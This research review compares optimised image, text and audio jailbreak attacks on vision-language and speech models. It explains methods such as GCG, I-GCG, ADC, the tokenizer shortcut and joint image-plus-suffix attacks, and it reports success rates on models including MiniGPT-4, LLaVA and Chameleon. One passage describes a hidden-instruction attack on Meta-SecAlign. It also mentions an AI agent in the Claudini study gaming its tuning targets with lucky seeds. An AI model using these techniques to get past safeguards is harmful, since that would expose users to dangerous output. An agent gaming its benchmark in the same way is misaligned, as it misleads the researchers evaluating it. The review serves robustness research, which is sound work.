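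Qi and colleagues ran their early comparison on an adapter model, the version of MiniGPT-4 that uses the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. Both attacks tried to make the model produce the same derogatory sentences, and both used the same number of tokens and steps. The text attack could use any string of words, but its loss never fell as low as the image attack's, even when the image had a pixel budget of only 16/255 and the text attack used about 12 times the compute.

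The researchers then paired each finished input with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each instruction and judged them by hand. The published percentages are consistent with 13 instructions about identity attacks, 9 about disinformation, 15 about violence or crime and 3 about harming humanity. The last column below uses those counts to calculate an overall rate.

| Attack | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Harm to humanity | All 40 |
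|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary image) | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 40% |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 78% |
| Image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 79% |
| Image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 82% |
| Text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 46% |

Overall, the text attack barely beat no attack. But it did well on identity attacks, and on disinformation it beat the most tightly limited image attack. Its average is low mainly because of violence and crime, where it oddly made the model safer, cutting the success rate from 50.1% with no attack to 24.0%.

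The targets may be part of the reason. They are insults and calls for harm, so an input optimised towards them may make the model rant instead of doing what the user asked. Researchers who later reused the image attack saw this happen when they asked MiniGPT-4 to write a computer virus and it produced a tirade about ignorant, careless humans spreading one. The targets can't be the whole explanation, though, because images optimised on the same sentences raised success on violence to 80% or more.

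The 50.1% baseline may also be wrong for the text attack, because it was measured with an ordinary picture accompanying the instructions, while the text attack ran without one. Without a picture, MiniGPT-4 is identical to Vicuna, which may refuse violent requests more often than MiniGPT-4 does with a picture. If so, the text attack lowered the success rate by less than the table suggests.

A second test fits the idea that the text attack interfered with following instructions. Qi and colleagues gave the model 1,225 openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, a task with no instruction to follow. When the model was given an ordinary image, an automatic scorer rated 34.8% of the continuations toxic in at least one way. The share was 54.8% with the text attack, 53.6% with the 16/255 image and 67.2% with the 64/255 image. The text attack therefore did about as well as the most limited image,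 despite its higher loss.

The text optimiser came from *AutoPrompt*, which predates GCG and did far worse than GCG in Zou and colleagues' tests. These results therefore show that image attacks beat a 2020 text optimiser, but do not show whether they would beat a better one.

### GCG on the same model

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, ran GCG on the same version of MiniGPT-4. They also optimised an image towards the same affirmative openings as GCG's text suffix, and called this a visual version of GCG. They trained both attacks on 66 requests from AdvBench and tested them on 100 others. An answer counted as a success only if a person judged it relevant, useful and harmful.

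| Attack | Training requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37% |
| GCG suffix | 68.2% | 50% |
| Image, derogatory sentences as targets | – | 64% |
| Image, affirmative openings as targets | 89.4% | 83% |

With the same targets, the image beat the suffix by 33 percentage points on new requests. The 95% interval is about 21 to 45 points, so this gap is much clearer than the jailbreak gap on LLaVA. The suffix lost 18 points between the training requests and the new ones, while the image lost only 6. Replacing AutoPrompt with GCG evidently wasn't enough for text to match the image on this model.

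Still, GCG's score looks low. It was only 13 points higher than with no attack, on a model that already complied with more than a third of the requests. In the LLaVA experiment, GCG reached 82% on a model whose baseline was 4%. The stricter standard for success probably accounts for some of the difference, but the run may also have been weak. Wang, Ji and colleagues used the published GCG code but didn't report how many steps it ran or how much compute it used.

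### How the tokenizer shortcut works

MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA pass the image to the language model as continuous vectors. Chameleon, a fusion model, rounds each image vector to a token, which blocks the gradient. To get around this, Rando and colleagues replaced the rounding with a small two-layer network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut. The idea comes from earlier attacks on image classifiers that round their inputs. Those attacks got useful gradients by replacing the rounding with a smooth function, even when it was only a rough approximation.

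Let hᵢ be one of the image vectors, each with 256 numbers. The real tokenizer finds the nearest codebook entry qᵢ, and the language model looks up that token's embedding, E(qᵢ), which has 4,096 numbers. The two versions of the shortcut replace different parts of this process.

The embedding shortcut skips the tokens altogether. Its network g turns the image vector directly into something the language model can use:

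input = g(hᵢ)

Rando and colleagues trained g on ordinary images so that its output would point in the same direction as the embedding obtained using the real tokenizer.

The one-hot shortcut keeps the tokens but makes the choice between them soft. Its network gives each token v a probability pᵢ(v), and the language model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

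input = Σᵥ pᵢ(v) E(v)

They trained this network to predict which token the real tokenizer would choose. If it gives one token a probability of 1, the result is exactly that token's embedding. But a probability near 1 leaves almost no gradient for the other tokens, so the researchers flattened the probabilities during the attack.

Both shortcuts let the attacker create inputs that the real model can never receive. If the one-hot shortcut gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the language model gets a blend of all three, and the attack may depend on each of them. The real tokenizer would pass on only one token, so the other two's contribution would be lost. The embedding shortcut allows even more freedom, because its output doesn't have to be a blend of real tokens.

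### Images against GCG on Chameleon

Rando and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on 80 harmful requests, using a new image or 20-token GCG addition for each request. Numbers in brackets are the requests that succeeded.

| Attack | Shortcut left in the model | Real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% (57) | 47.5% (38) |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% (56) | 0% (0) |
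| GCG | – | 63.8% (51) |
| None | – | 2.5% (2) |

The paper's claim that images outperform text depends on a gap of six requests (71.3% against 63.8%), which could easily be chance and appears only with the shortcut in the model. With the real tokenizer, GCG beats the better kind of image by 13 requests. The 95% interval for that lead is about 1 to 31 percentage points, so text was probably the stronger attack on Chameleon as its developers built it.

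An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can leave the shortcut in, but someone who can alter the model doesn't need an adversarial image. Rando and colleagues also found the direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing, and subtracted it. This jailbroke the model on 81.3% of the requests with no adversarial input. The success rates of image attacks with the shortcut are useful for studying how well gradients work on a smoothed version of Chameleon, but they are little help in judging what an attacker would gain from using images.

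The researchers also made universal attacks by optimising one input on up to 20 separate requests and testing it on the same 80 requests. They ran the image attacks in these results with the shortcut in place.

| Requests used for optimisation | Image, one-hot shortcut | Image, embedding shortcut | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 31.3% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 51.3% | 72.5% | 46.3% |

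The best image beat the best GCG result by 72.5% to 50.0%, a gap of 18 requests, which is too large to be chance. However, that image was made with the embedding shortcut, and the images made for single requests with that shortcut never worked through the real tokenizer. The one-hot image is more likely to work through the real tokenizer, but it led GCG by only three requests with the shortcut still in place. Rando and colleagues give no real-tokenizer rates for the universal images. If the one-hot image lost as large a share of its successes as the single-request images did, its rate would fall to about 36%, well below GCG's.

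### Where the threefold saving in compute comes from

Rando and colleagues also state that the images needed a third of the compute. They estimated this by counting how many tokens each attack processes in about 100 steps, roughly what a successful attack of either kind took, and by treating a backward pass as three times as expensive as a forward pass. The calculation goes like this:

| | Image | GCG |
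|---|---|---|
| Tokens the attacker controls | 1,024 | 20 |
| Forward passes per step | 1 | 512 |
| Backward passes per step | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens in forward passes, 100 steps | 102,400 | 1,024,000 |
| Tokens in backward passes, 100 steps | 102,400 | 2,000 |
| Total, with backward passes counted three times | 409,600 | 1,030,000 |

The ratio is 2.5, which the paper rounds up to 3. (The paper has about 20,000 backward tokens for GCG instead of 2,000, but this hardly affects the total.)

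The largest omission from this estimate is the request and the target response. If they add 80 tokens, GCG takes about 12 times as much compute as the image attack under the same assumptions, unless the software reuses earlier computations. The estimate also leaves out the image encoder, the shortcut network and the training of that network, all of which would add to the image attack's compute.

The paper's count also includes only the steps that a successful attack needed. The full runs were 500 steps for the image attack and 200 for GCG. By the paper's method of counting, they come to 2.05 million for the image attack and 2.06 million for GCG, so the image attack's advantage disappears. Including the 80 shared tokens, GCG's full run takes nearly five times as much as the image attack's. The image attack probably took less computation, but how much less depends on what one counts.

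### An image and a suffix together

A person jailbreaking their own chatbot can usually choose both the picture and the text, so they don't have to pick the stronger attack. Write L(x, s) for the loss with image x and suffix s, and ∅ for an input left blank. Then

min L(x, s) ≤ min L(x, ∅) and min L(x, s) ≤ min L(∅, s)

where the left side is the minimum over both inputs. The best combined attack can't have a higher loss than the best single one, because the attacker can always leave one input blank. The formula doesn't show how much the combination helps or whether a search will find it.

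Combining image and text attacks helped a good deal on MiniGPT-4. Wang, Ji and colleagues started with an image of random noise and, with no text in the input, optimised it for 5,000 steps to make the model produce derogatory sentences. They then added a 20-token suffix and optimised the image and suffix together for another 2,000 steps to make the model begin its replies affirmatively. One backward pass gave gradients for both the pixels and the tokens. Projected gradient descent updated the image and GCG updated the suffix, with ten image updates for every text update. The resulting pair jailbroke the model on 96% of new AdvBench requests.

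The researchers also left out parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| | Affirmative openings only | Derogatory sentences, then affirmative openings |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 83% | 89% |
| Image and suffix | 92% | 96% |

Adding the suffix raised success by 9 points in one case and 7 in the other. With 100 requests, neither gain would be convincing on its own, but success rose in both cases. The suffix helped even though GCG alone had been much weaker than the image alone.

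To check whether any extra input would have helped, Wang, Ji and colleagues optimised two images together, using the same two stages. Two images take up 64 tokens in MiniGPT-4, while an image and a suffix take up 52. They tested both pairs on the 40 instructions from the earlier MiniGPT-4 study, with five answers to each.

| Attack | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Harm to humanity | All 40 |
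|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two images | 78.5% | 68.9% | 85.3% | 6.7% | 74% |
| Image and suffix | 87.7% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 46.7% | 91% |

The image and suffix together did better than two images in every category and used fewer tokens. (The overall rates are again calculated from the number of instructions in each category.) Even a single image optimised only on the derogatory sentences did better than two images, succeeding about 82% of the time on these instructions.

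With two images, the model often agreed to the request twice, or agreed and then stopped. Wang, Ji and colleagues think that both images pushed the model towards the same opening and left the request with too little influence on the answer. Over-trained images caused the same failure on LLaVA. A jailbreak needs only enough input to get past the refusal, and pushing the model harder towards "Sure" doesn't improve the answer.

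However, the researchers point out that VLMs of this kind usually train on one image at a time, so two images may have confused the model. A fairer test would use a model trained on several images at a time and also include two suffixes. The result is good evidence that more image tokens don't automatically make an attack stronger, but weaker evidence that text can do something images can't.

Treating images and text as competing options is somewhat artificial for jailbreaks. A developer who finds that images are stronger and defends only against them would still face attackers who use text or combine the two. The comparison is more realistic for a hijack, where a third party may control a picture on a web page but not what the user types.

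### Joint attacks since 2025

More recent joint attacks also beat their single-input versions, but results differ on which input is stronger. In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, both with 7 billion parameters. They alternated between improving the image while holding the text suffix fixed and improving the suffix while holding the image fixed. The table shows how often universal attacks succeeded on new requests, as judged by GPT-4.

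| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix, 20 tokens | 75% | 77% |
| Image, no limit | 46% | 66% |
| Image and 10-token suffix | 80% | 85% |

This time GCG beat the image attack on both models. But the image attack used derogatory sentences as targets, while GCG used affirmative openings. On MiniGPT-4, that choice of targets lowered the image attack's score by 19 points, so it could explain much of the gap here. When the attacks could optimise a new input for each request, the image attack did better than GCG on LLaVA-1.5 (70% to 50%) and worse on MiniGPT-v2 (51% to 65%).

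The joint attack beat GCG by a small margin, but with a suffix half as long. On LLaVA-1.5, its lead depends on how success is judged. When the researchers counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, GCG scored 92% and the joint attack 88%.

The text in a joint attack can be readable. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *JPS*, used an image with a pixel budget of 32/255 to get past the refusal and a readable prompt to improve the answer. A group of AI agents wrote the prompt by grading the model's answers, summarising what was wrong with them and revising the instructions. The researchers then removed each part in turn and tested the rest on 200 harmful requests.

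| Attack | InternVL2-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt alone | 18.5% | 42.5% | 96.5% |
| Image alone | 80.5% | 81.0% | 84.0% |
| Both | 93.5% | 89.5% | 98.0% |

The image accounted for most of the attack's success on InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, but on MiniGPT-4 the prompt alone worked better than the image alone. Both earlier experiments had found images clearly stronger on MiniGPT-4, but they compared images only with strings of optimised tokens. Ordinary written instructions were a much better text attack on that model.

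The prompt was meant to improve answers, not to overcome refusals, so its low scores on the other two models don't show that text is weak there. In the same study, PAIR, an older text-only method in which one language model keeps rewriting the request until another complies, reached 60.5% on InternVL2 and 51.5% on Qwen2-VL.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of optimised images and optimised text, matched in this way, on the open VLMs of 2025 and 2026. Image attacks still work on these models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report average success rates of 84% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 86% on InternVL3.5-8B and 98% on Gemma-3-12B with full access, but they ran no optimised text attack. Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, compared GCG with image attacks on five open models and got a mixed ranking, but they had built the attacks on a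 different model.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* does give a hint as to why images are easy to optimise. The researchers made two separate jailbreak images for Qwen3-VL and blended one gradually into the other. Only 12 of 21 points along the straight path still worked. They then optimised a third image xᶜ that bends the path between the original two, x₁ and x₂:

x(u) = (1 − u)² x₁ + 2u(1 − u) xᶜ + u² x₂

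As u goes from 0 to 1, the formula moves from one jailbreak image to the other. All 21 images on the curved path jailbroke the model, and the loss stayed close to zero. In this example, at least, successful images form a connected region that an optimiser can move through in small steps, while text has no such path between two suffixes.

The closest recent equivalent of a matched comparison uses sound instead of images. In *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) attacked four models that take speech and text, including Qwen2.5 Omni and Gemma 3N. They optimised a sound clip with projected gradient descent, a text suffix with GCG, or both at once. They ran each attack for 1,000 steps on the same eight requests and tested it on 480 others with five random seeds.

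Sound attacks consistently did worse than text attacks, although the usual argument predicts the opposite because sound is continuous, like an image. A suffix of 16 tokens succeeded 59% of the time on Qwen2.5 Omni and 90.9% on Qwen2 Audio. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the speech encoder weakens the changes to the sound before they reach the language model.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. The sound could change by at most 0.001, on a scale where the loudest possible value is normally 1, while the suffix could be anything. But GCG still did better despite testing only 32 candidates per step instead of its usual 512. A continuous input therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, although a looser limit on the sound might change the result.

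Combining sound with a GCG suffix raised success on all four models, by a factor of between 1.5 and 20. On Gemma 3N, GCG alone reached only a 3% success rate and sound alone had little effect, but some combinations of a longer clip and a medium-length suffix jailbroke the model. Attacking one input at a time would have made it look much safer than it was.

Krishnan and colleagues also compared the internal state of Qwen2.5 Omni under the suffix alone, the sound alone, both and neither. With their best attack, a simple classifier could distinguish these four cases 99% of the time from two numbers. This suggests that the suffix and the sound affect the model in partly different ways, which would explain why they work better together. An attacker can also find the suffix first and then fit the sound to it. This was four to six times faster than optimising them together, but lowered the success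 rate by about 10 percentage points on average.

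## How far the optimiser and its settings decide the result

A text attack can score badly, as GCG did on Gemma 3N, either because the model resists optimised text or because the search missed text that would have worked. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Carlini and colleagues had this problem in 2023, when their text attacks on an aligned model nearly always failed but their image attacks always succeeded.

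### Text at 8%, images at 100%

The researchers took conversations between a person and an assistant, cut each one off after a random number of turns, and tried to make the model produce one to three tokens of toxic text. The attacker could choose up to 30 tokens. Chat software opens the assistant's turn with a marker that the attacker couldn't change, so the attacker's tokens never came directly before the reply.

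They tried two optimisers on three language models. GBDA works with blends of words, while ARCA swaps real tokens, much as AutoPrompt does.

| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (aligned) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

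A low score on this test doesn't have to come from alignment. LLaMA had no safety training, yet ARCA scored only 2% on it when the attack's tokens came before the question. So although ARCA's drop from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna looks like the effect of safety training, it could have another cause.

The image attack used toxic phrases and conversations from the same sources. It succeeded every time on four models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. The pixel changes were small even though the attack had almost no limit. LLaVA needed the smallest, with an average distance of 0.86 from the starting image, compared with 2.51 to 3.91 for the others. (The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, but these distances differ by a factor of three to five.)

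MiniGPT-4's developers left the weights of its Vicuna model unchanged. Vicuna will evidently write toxic text if it receives the right vectors. It could still be safe against all the vectors that real words produce, which is the only safety that matters against a text attack.

### A test with a known solution

To check whether the search was at fault, Carlini and colleagues built cases in which they knew that a solution existed. They did it by brute force:

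1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Put up to a million different token sequences in front of it, and record what the model writes after the passage each time.
3. Keep the passage if the model nearly always continues it in the same way but occasionally writes something else.
4. Make the rarest continuation the target, and ask the optimiser to find any sequence that produces it.

In their example, a model that reads "Barack" almost always continues with "Obama". If "The first name [" comes before "Barack", however, the model will probably close the bracket instead. The optimiser would have to find text that produces the closing bracket, but not necessarily the same text as the brute-force search.

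The researchers fixed the rarity of the targets at one in a million and varied the length of the attack from 2 to 20 tokens. They also gave the optimisers more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Tokens the optimiser could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
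| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA failed to find the solution in almost nine out of ten cases, and it still failed in most cases when given ten times the tokens. Random guessing would solve about 23% of the cases (1 − e^(−0.256)) with the 256,000 forward passes that GCG uses by default. ARCA may have used far fewer passes, but a gradient-guided search should do much better than guessing.

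The test used GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, and the target outputs were harmless. It therefore shows that the optimisers were weak, but not that they missed a text attack that would have made Vicuna produce harmful output. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that such attacks exist, based on the optimisers' failures and the success of image attacks. They expected a better text optimiser to make aligned models produce harmful output.

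### How the conjecture turned out

Carlini and Nasr, two of the people behind the conjecture, co-wrote the GCG paper, which came out later the same year. Zou and colleagues used each of four optimisers to optimise one suffix on 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 others. All four optimisers had the same number of tokens and steps.

| Optimiser | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 6% | 0% |
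| PEZ | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 98% | 84% |

The conjecture was right, but a better optimiser can't be the whole reason Zou and colleagues succeeded, because AutoPrompt dates from 2020 and did as well as GCG on Vicuna. They also set a different task. They tried to make the model begin its reply to a harmful request by agreeing, whereas Carlini and colleagues had tried to force toxic words into a harmless conversation. The two groups may also have used different versions of Vicuna, since the earlier paper links to a variant called StableVicuna.

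Later variants of GCG improved on it again. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, ran GCG and a successor called I-GCG on 50 harmful requests, with a new 20-token suffix for each. GCG succeeded on 58% of requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat and 74% with Llama-2-13B-Chat, and I-GCG succeeded on 100% with both. Lengthening GCG's suffix to 30 tokens only raised its rates to 64% and 80%, so the choice of method mattered much more than the extra room. (The success test looked for refusal phrases, which tends to flatter every attack.)

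I-GCG can change several tokens in one step and also uses different target responses. Its reported gain therefore reflects both a better search and a better target, as with the move from ARCA to GCG.

### Thirty-three text optimisers on one budget

*Claudini*, first released in March 2026 and revised in November, separates the effect of the optimiser from that of its settings. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues took 33 text optimisers published between 2019 and 2026 and removed the parts specific to jailbreaks. They then tested how well each one could force a model to output random target tokens, using the same loss, suffix length and compute for all of them.

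The researchers tried to improve on these methods with Bayesian tuning and with an AI agent. For the tuning, a program called Optuna ran 100 trials for each of 25 methods, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. The agent, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, could read the code and results of all 33 methods, write a new optimiser, see its loss and try again.

The table gives the average loss per target token on targets that neither had used during development. Lower is better.

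| Method | Average of five models | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 11.01 | 11.17 | 12.15 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | 11.67 | 7.55 |
| ARCA | 7.11 | 12.26 | 9.51 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 5.32 | 3.05 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 4.04 | 3.69 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.51 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Best agent-designed method (v82) | 1.85 | 0.27 | 4.49 |

A loss of 4.43 means the model gives the target tokens an average probability of about 1% (geometric mean). A loss of 2.51 corresponds to about 8%, and 1.85 to about 16%. Tuning alone made GCG better than untuned I-GCG, so when a new method beats default GCG, the difference could easily come from tuning rather than a better algorithm.

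Another agent, using GPT-5.5, accidentally ran a modern version of the brute-force test. The suffix was longer than the target, so the agent started the search with the target text already in the suffix. On Qwen this brought the loss on new targets down to 0.04, compared with 2.24 for the best tuned method. The researchers excluded the trick because they learned nothing about optimisers from it, but it proves that very good solutions existed. Text optimisers were still missing them, despite having improved a great deal since ARCA.

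### Small steps for text after all

The agents mostly recombined existing ideas. Claude and another model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination, built around a 2024 method called ADC. ADC gives every word in the vocabulary a weight at each position of the suffix and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, in small steps like those of an image attack.

A blend of words can't be typed as text, which is why GBDA and PEZ failed. ADC removes the blending gradually. If the model currently gets w of the target tokens wrong on average, ADC allows 2^w words to share each position. Five wrong tokens allow 32 words, and zero wrong tokens allow only one, which makes the suffix ordinary text. Throughout the run, the software also rounds each position to the word with the most weight and keeps the best real suffix found so far.

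This also changes what a step costs. One of Claude's versions improves six suffixes in parallel. If it runs a forward and a backward pass for each, then another forward pass to check the rounded suffix, a step takes

6 × (6 + 2) N(c + s) = 48N(c + s)

where N is again the number of model parameters, c the shared tokens and s the suffix. GCG's usual 512 candidates take 1,030N(c + s), so the newer method gets about 21 steps for each of GCG's. The high price of a text step comes from GCG's way of searching more than from text itself.

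The gains carried over to two realistic attacks. The first targeted Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The researchers hid an instruction to output a particular word, followed by an optimised 20-token suffix. The best tuned existing method succeeded on 82% of 50 tasks, and the best agent-designed methods succeeded on all 50. The second was jailbreaking GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best agent-designed method reached an 80% success rate, while existing methods stayed below 50%.

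The attacks on Meta-SecAlign used token IDs directly, and some of the suffixes might turn into different tokens if someone typed them as text. That could lower the success rates against a real product.

### What this does to the older comparisons

The early MiniGPT-4 comparison is the most dated because its text attack followed AutoPrompt, whose average loss in *Claudini* is more than twice that of default GCG. Image attacks may well still be stronger on that model, but the size of their lead in 2023 is no longer informative.

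In jailbreak tests on LLaVA, the best image attacks beat GCG by 10 points. That LLaVA used Llama-2-13B-Chat as its language model, and when Mu and colleagues tested the same language model without an image encoder, I-GCG beat GCG by 26 points. They built a separate suffix for each request, which is easier than building one that works for all requests. Even so, a 10-point lead over default GCG is too small to rank image attacks above text attacks.

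The hijack results, where GCG trailed by up to 100 points, are harder to overturn. *Claudini*'s task of forcing exact tokens is the closest to a retest, and newer methods helped least on Llama 2. On Llama-2-7B, the agents' best method did slightly worse than default GCG, and tuned GCG beat everything else. Tuning might raise GCG's 13.5% on the fixed sentence considerably, particularly as many of its outputs were near misses, but I-GCG and its successors give less reason to expect text attacks to match image attacks. Those methods also had to fit only one target at a time, whereas a hijack has to work on thousands of prompts.

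On Chameleon, GCG already beat images that went through the real tokenizer, so a better text optimiser would extend its lead.

### Images depend on their settings too

Image attacks are also sensitive to settings, and Chameleon provides the clearest case. The one-hot shortcut that Rando and colleagues used gives each possible token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread. If the network gives token v a score z(v), then

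p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 12. At T = 1, the weaker token gets a probability of 0.0006%, so small changes to the image have almost no effect on it and the gradient is close to zero. At T = 6 the weaker token gets 12%, and at T = 10 it gets 23%. The gradient is now useful, but the language model receives a blend that the real tokenizer would never produce.

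| Temperature | Success with the shortcut | Success with the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 24.4% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| 6 | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 46.8% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 25.6% | 0% |

GCG scored 63.8% on the same model. At five of the six temperatures, the paper would have reported that text beats images even with the shortcut in place. (Some of these percentages are impossible with the full set of 80 requests, so a few runs probably dropped out, but the differences are far too large for that to matter.)

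The target response mattered as much with the embedding shortcut as with the one-hot shortcut. Mentioning the request after "Sure" raised the embedding attack's success from 18.8% to 70.0%. Rando and colleagues then tried penalising the word "I", which often starts refusals, but this cut the one-hot attack's success from 71.3% to 44.3%.

The paper describes a search over temperatures and targets for its image attack, but only one configuration of GCG, the text attack. That was reasonable for a paper introducing a new image attack, but it weakens the comparison with text attacks.

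Attacks on embeddings, which are continuous like images, can also fail because of their settings. Researchers had reported that one such attack succeeded only 15.7% and 9.6% of the time against two models with a defence called circuit breakers. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports 100% on both after changes to the optimiser, the starting text and the number of answers sampled. The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate. Some of the gain may come from sampling more answers.

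Researchers sometimes overestimate robustness even in image classifiers, where they have studied these attacks the longest. A leading security conference accepted a paper on SABRE, a defence that appeared to hold attacks to an 11% success rate. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced that result to a bug, and changing one line of code raised the success rate to 100%.

### Have image attacks had as much effort?

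*Claudini* compared dozens of optimisers for text attacks, with the same compute budget and equal tuning, but nobody seems to have done this for image attacks on VLMs. Most image-attack papers still start from projected gradient descent and change other parts of the attack. For example, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) restricts the kinds of image the optimiser may produce and replaces the usual loss with one based on meaning, to try to make one image work on models the attacker can't access.

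The large gains from *Attention Hijacking* and from varied target replies suggest that ordinary image attacks could be much stronger. But an attack that already succeeds 99% or 100% of the time can barely improve, so more effort on images would change little in the two LLaVA hijacks. It could change a lot on Chameleon, where image attacks reached only 47.5% through the real tokenizer. A better way of getting gradients through the tokenizer might reverse GCG's lead there. Because the effort was unequal, the results probably understate the strength of text attacks on adapter models and of image attacks on fusion models.

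### What a sweep can show

A hyperparameter sweep runs the same attack with many settings and usually reports the best result. Let A be the success rate of the best input of a given kind, for example the best 20-token suffix, and let a₁ to aₘ be the true success rates of the inputs that m runs find. Then

max(a₁, …, aₘ) ≤ A

because every input that a run finds is one of those the best input competes with. A sweep therefore gives a lower bound on how strong an attack can be. Two lower bounds don't establish a ranking. If images reach 92% and text reaches 82%, the best text could still be stronger than the best image. The exception is an attack that reaches 100%, which the other can only tie.

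The inequality applies to true success rates, but a measured rate can exceed the true one by luck. Suppose ten settings all have a true success rate of 60%, and the experimenter tests each on 100 prompts. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score 67.5% on average. A rival attack with the same true rate but only one setting would average 60% and appear 7.5 points weaker. Retesting the winning setting on new prompts removes this bias.

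*Claudini* shows how tuning an attack can overfit it to the training targets. As Optuna tuned the existing methods, their loss on the training targets kept falling while the loss on new targets stalled. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to search for lucky random seeds and to start each attack from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell to 0.028, with no comparable gain on new targets. A researcher who tries a few seeds and reports the best one is overfitting in a similar but milder way.

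Settings that work well on one model can work badly on another. All the Optuna tuning was done on Qwen, where it cut ADC's loss from 8.62 to 5.24. On Llama-2-7B, the same settings raised the loss from 6.63 to 10.89. Results from a sweep on one model are therefore poor evidence of an attack's strength on another, and a fair comparison requires tuning both attacks on the model being tested.

Experimenters can check how loose a lower bound is. They can plot the best result so far against the number of settings tried, and if the curve is still rising, the sweep stopped too early. They can also test whether the optimiser does as well as a known solution. The brute-force test does this for text. For images, any image that succeeds within a small pixel budget is also allowed under a larger one, so an attack with the larger budget should do at least as well. The unrestricted jailbreak run on LLaVA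 failed this check, scoring 64% while the restricted images scored 92%.

An upper bound on the strength of a text attack would require trying every possible input or proving that none of them works. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion two-token suffixes, and trying them all takes a lot of compute but is possible. There are about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens, which is too many to try.

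## Whether attacks carry over to models they were not built on

An attacker who can only prompt a closed model can optimise an image or a text suffix on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the closed one. When attackers have full access to adapter models, optimised images mostly beat optimised text. In early transfer tests, optimised text did better, because the images hardly ever worked on a second model.

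### Images that worked only where they were made

In the LLaVA experiment, an image trained on LLaVA to force a fixed sentence never produced that sentence on BLIP-2, another open VLM. An image trained on BLIP-2 failed on LLaVA in the same way. An image trained jointly on LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, forced the sentence 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but 0% on BLIP-2.

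There was a little progress that a count of exact matches doesn't show. During training, the loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that loss is an average per token, the probability of a typical target token rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%. That is still far too low to produce a whole sentence, but the researchers thought training on more models at once might help.

Two of them later joined a much larger test of that idea. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. Most came from the Prismatic suite, which combines several image encoders with several language models, so the researchers could change one part at a time. They optimised each image for 50,000 steps to make harmful answers more likely across many requests.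 Claude 3 Opus then rated answers to new requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for being both harmful and useful, so gibberish scored low. The researchers converted these ratings to percentages.

Every image jailbroke the model it was made on in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model, and regardless of whether the attack started from noise or a photograph.

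Building an image to attack eight models at once didn't make it carry over to other models either. The researchers made one image for each of three groups of eight models, and each image jailbroke every model in its group but none outside it. Oddly, jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

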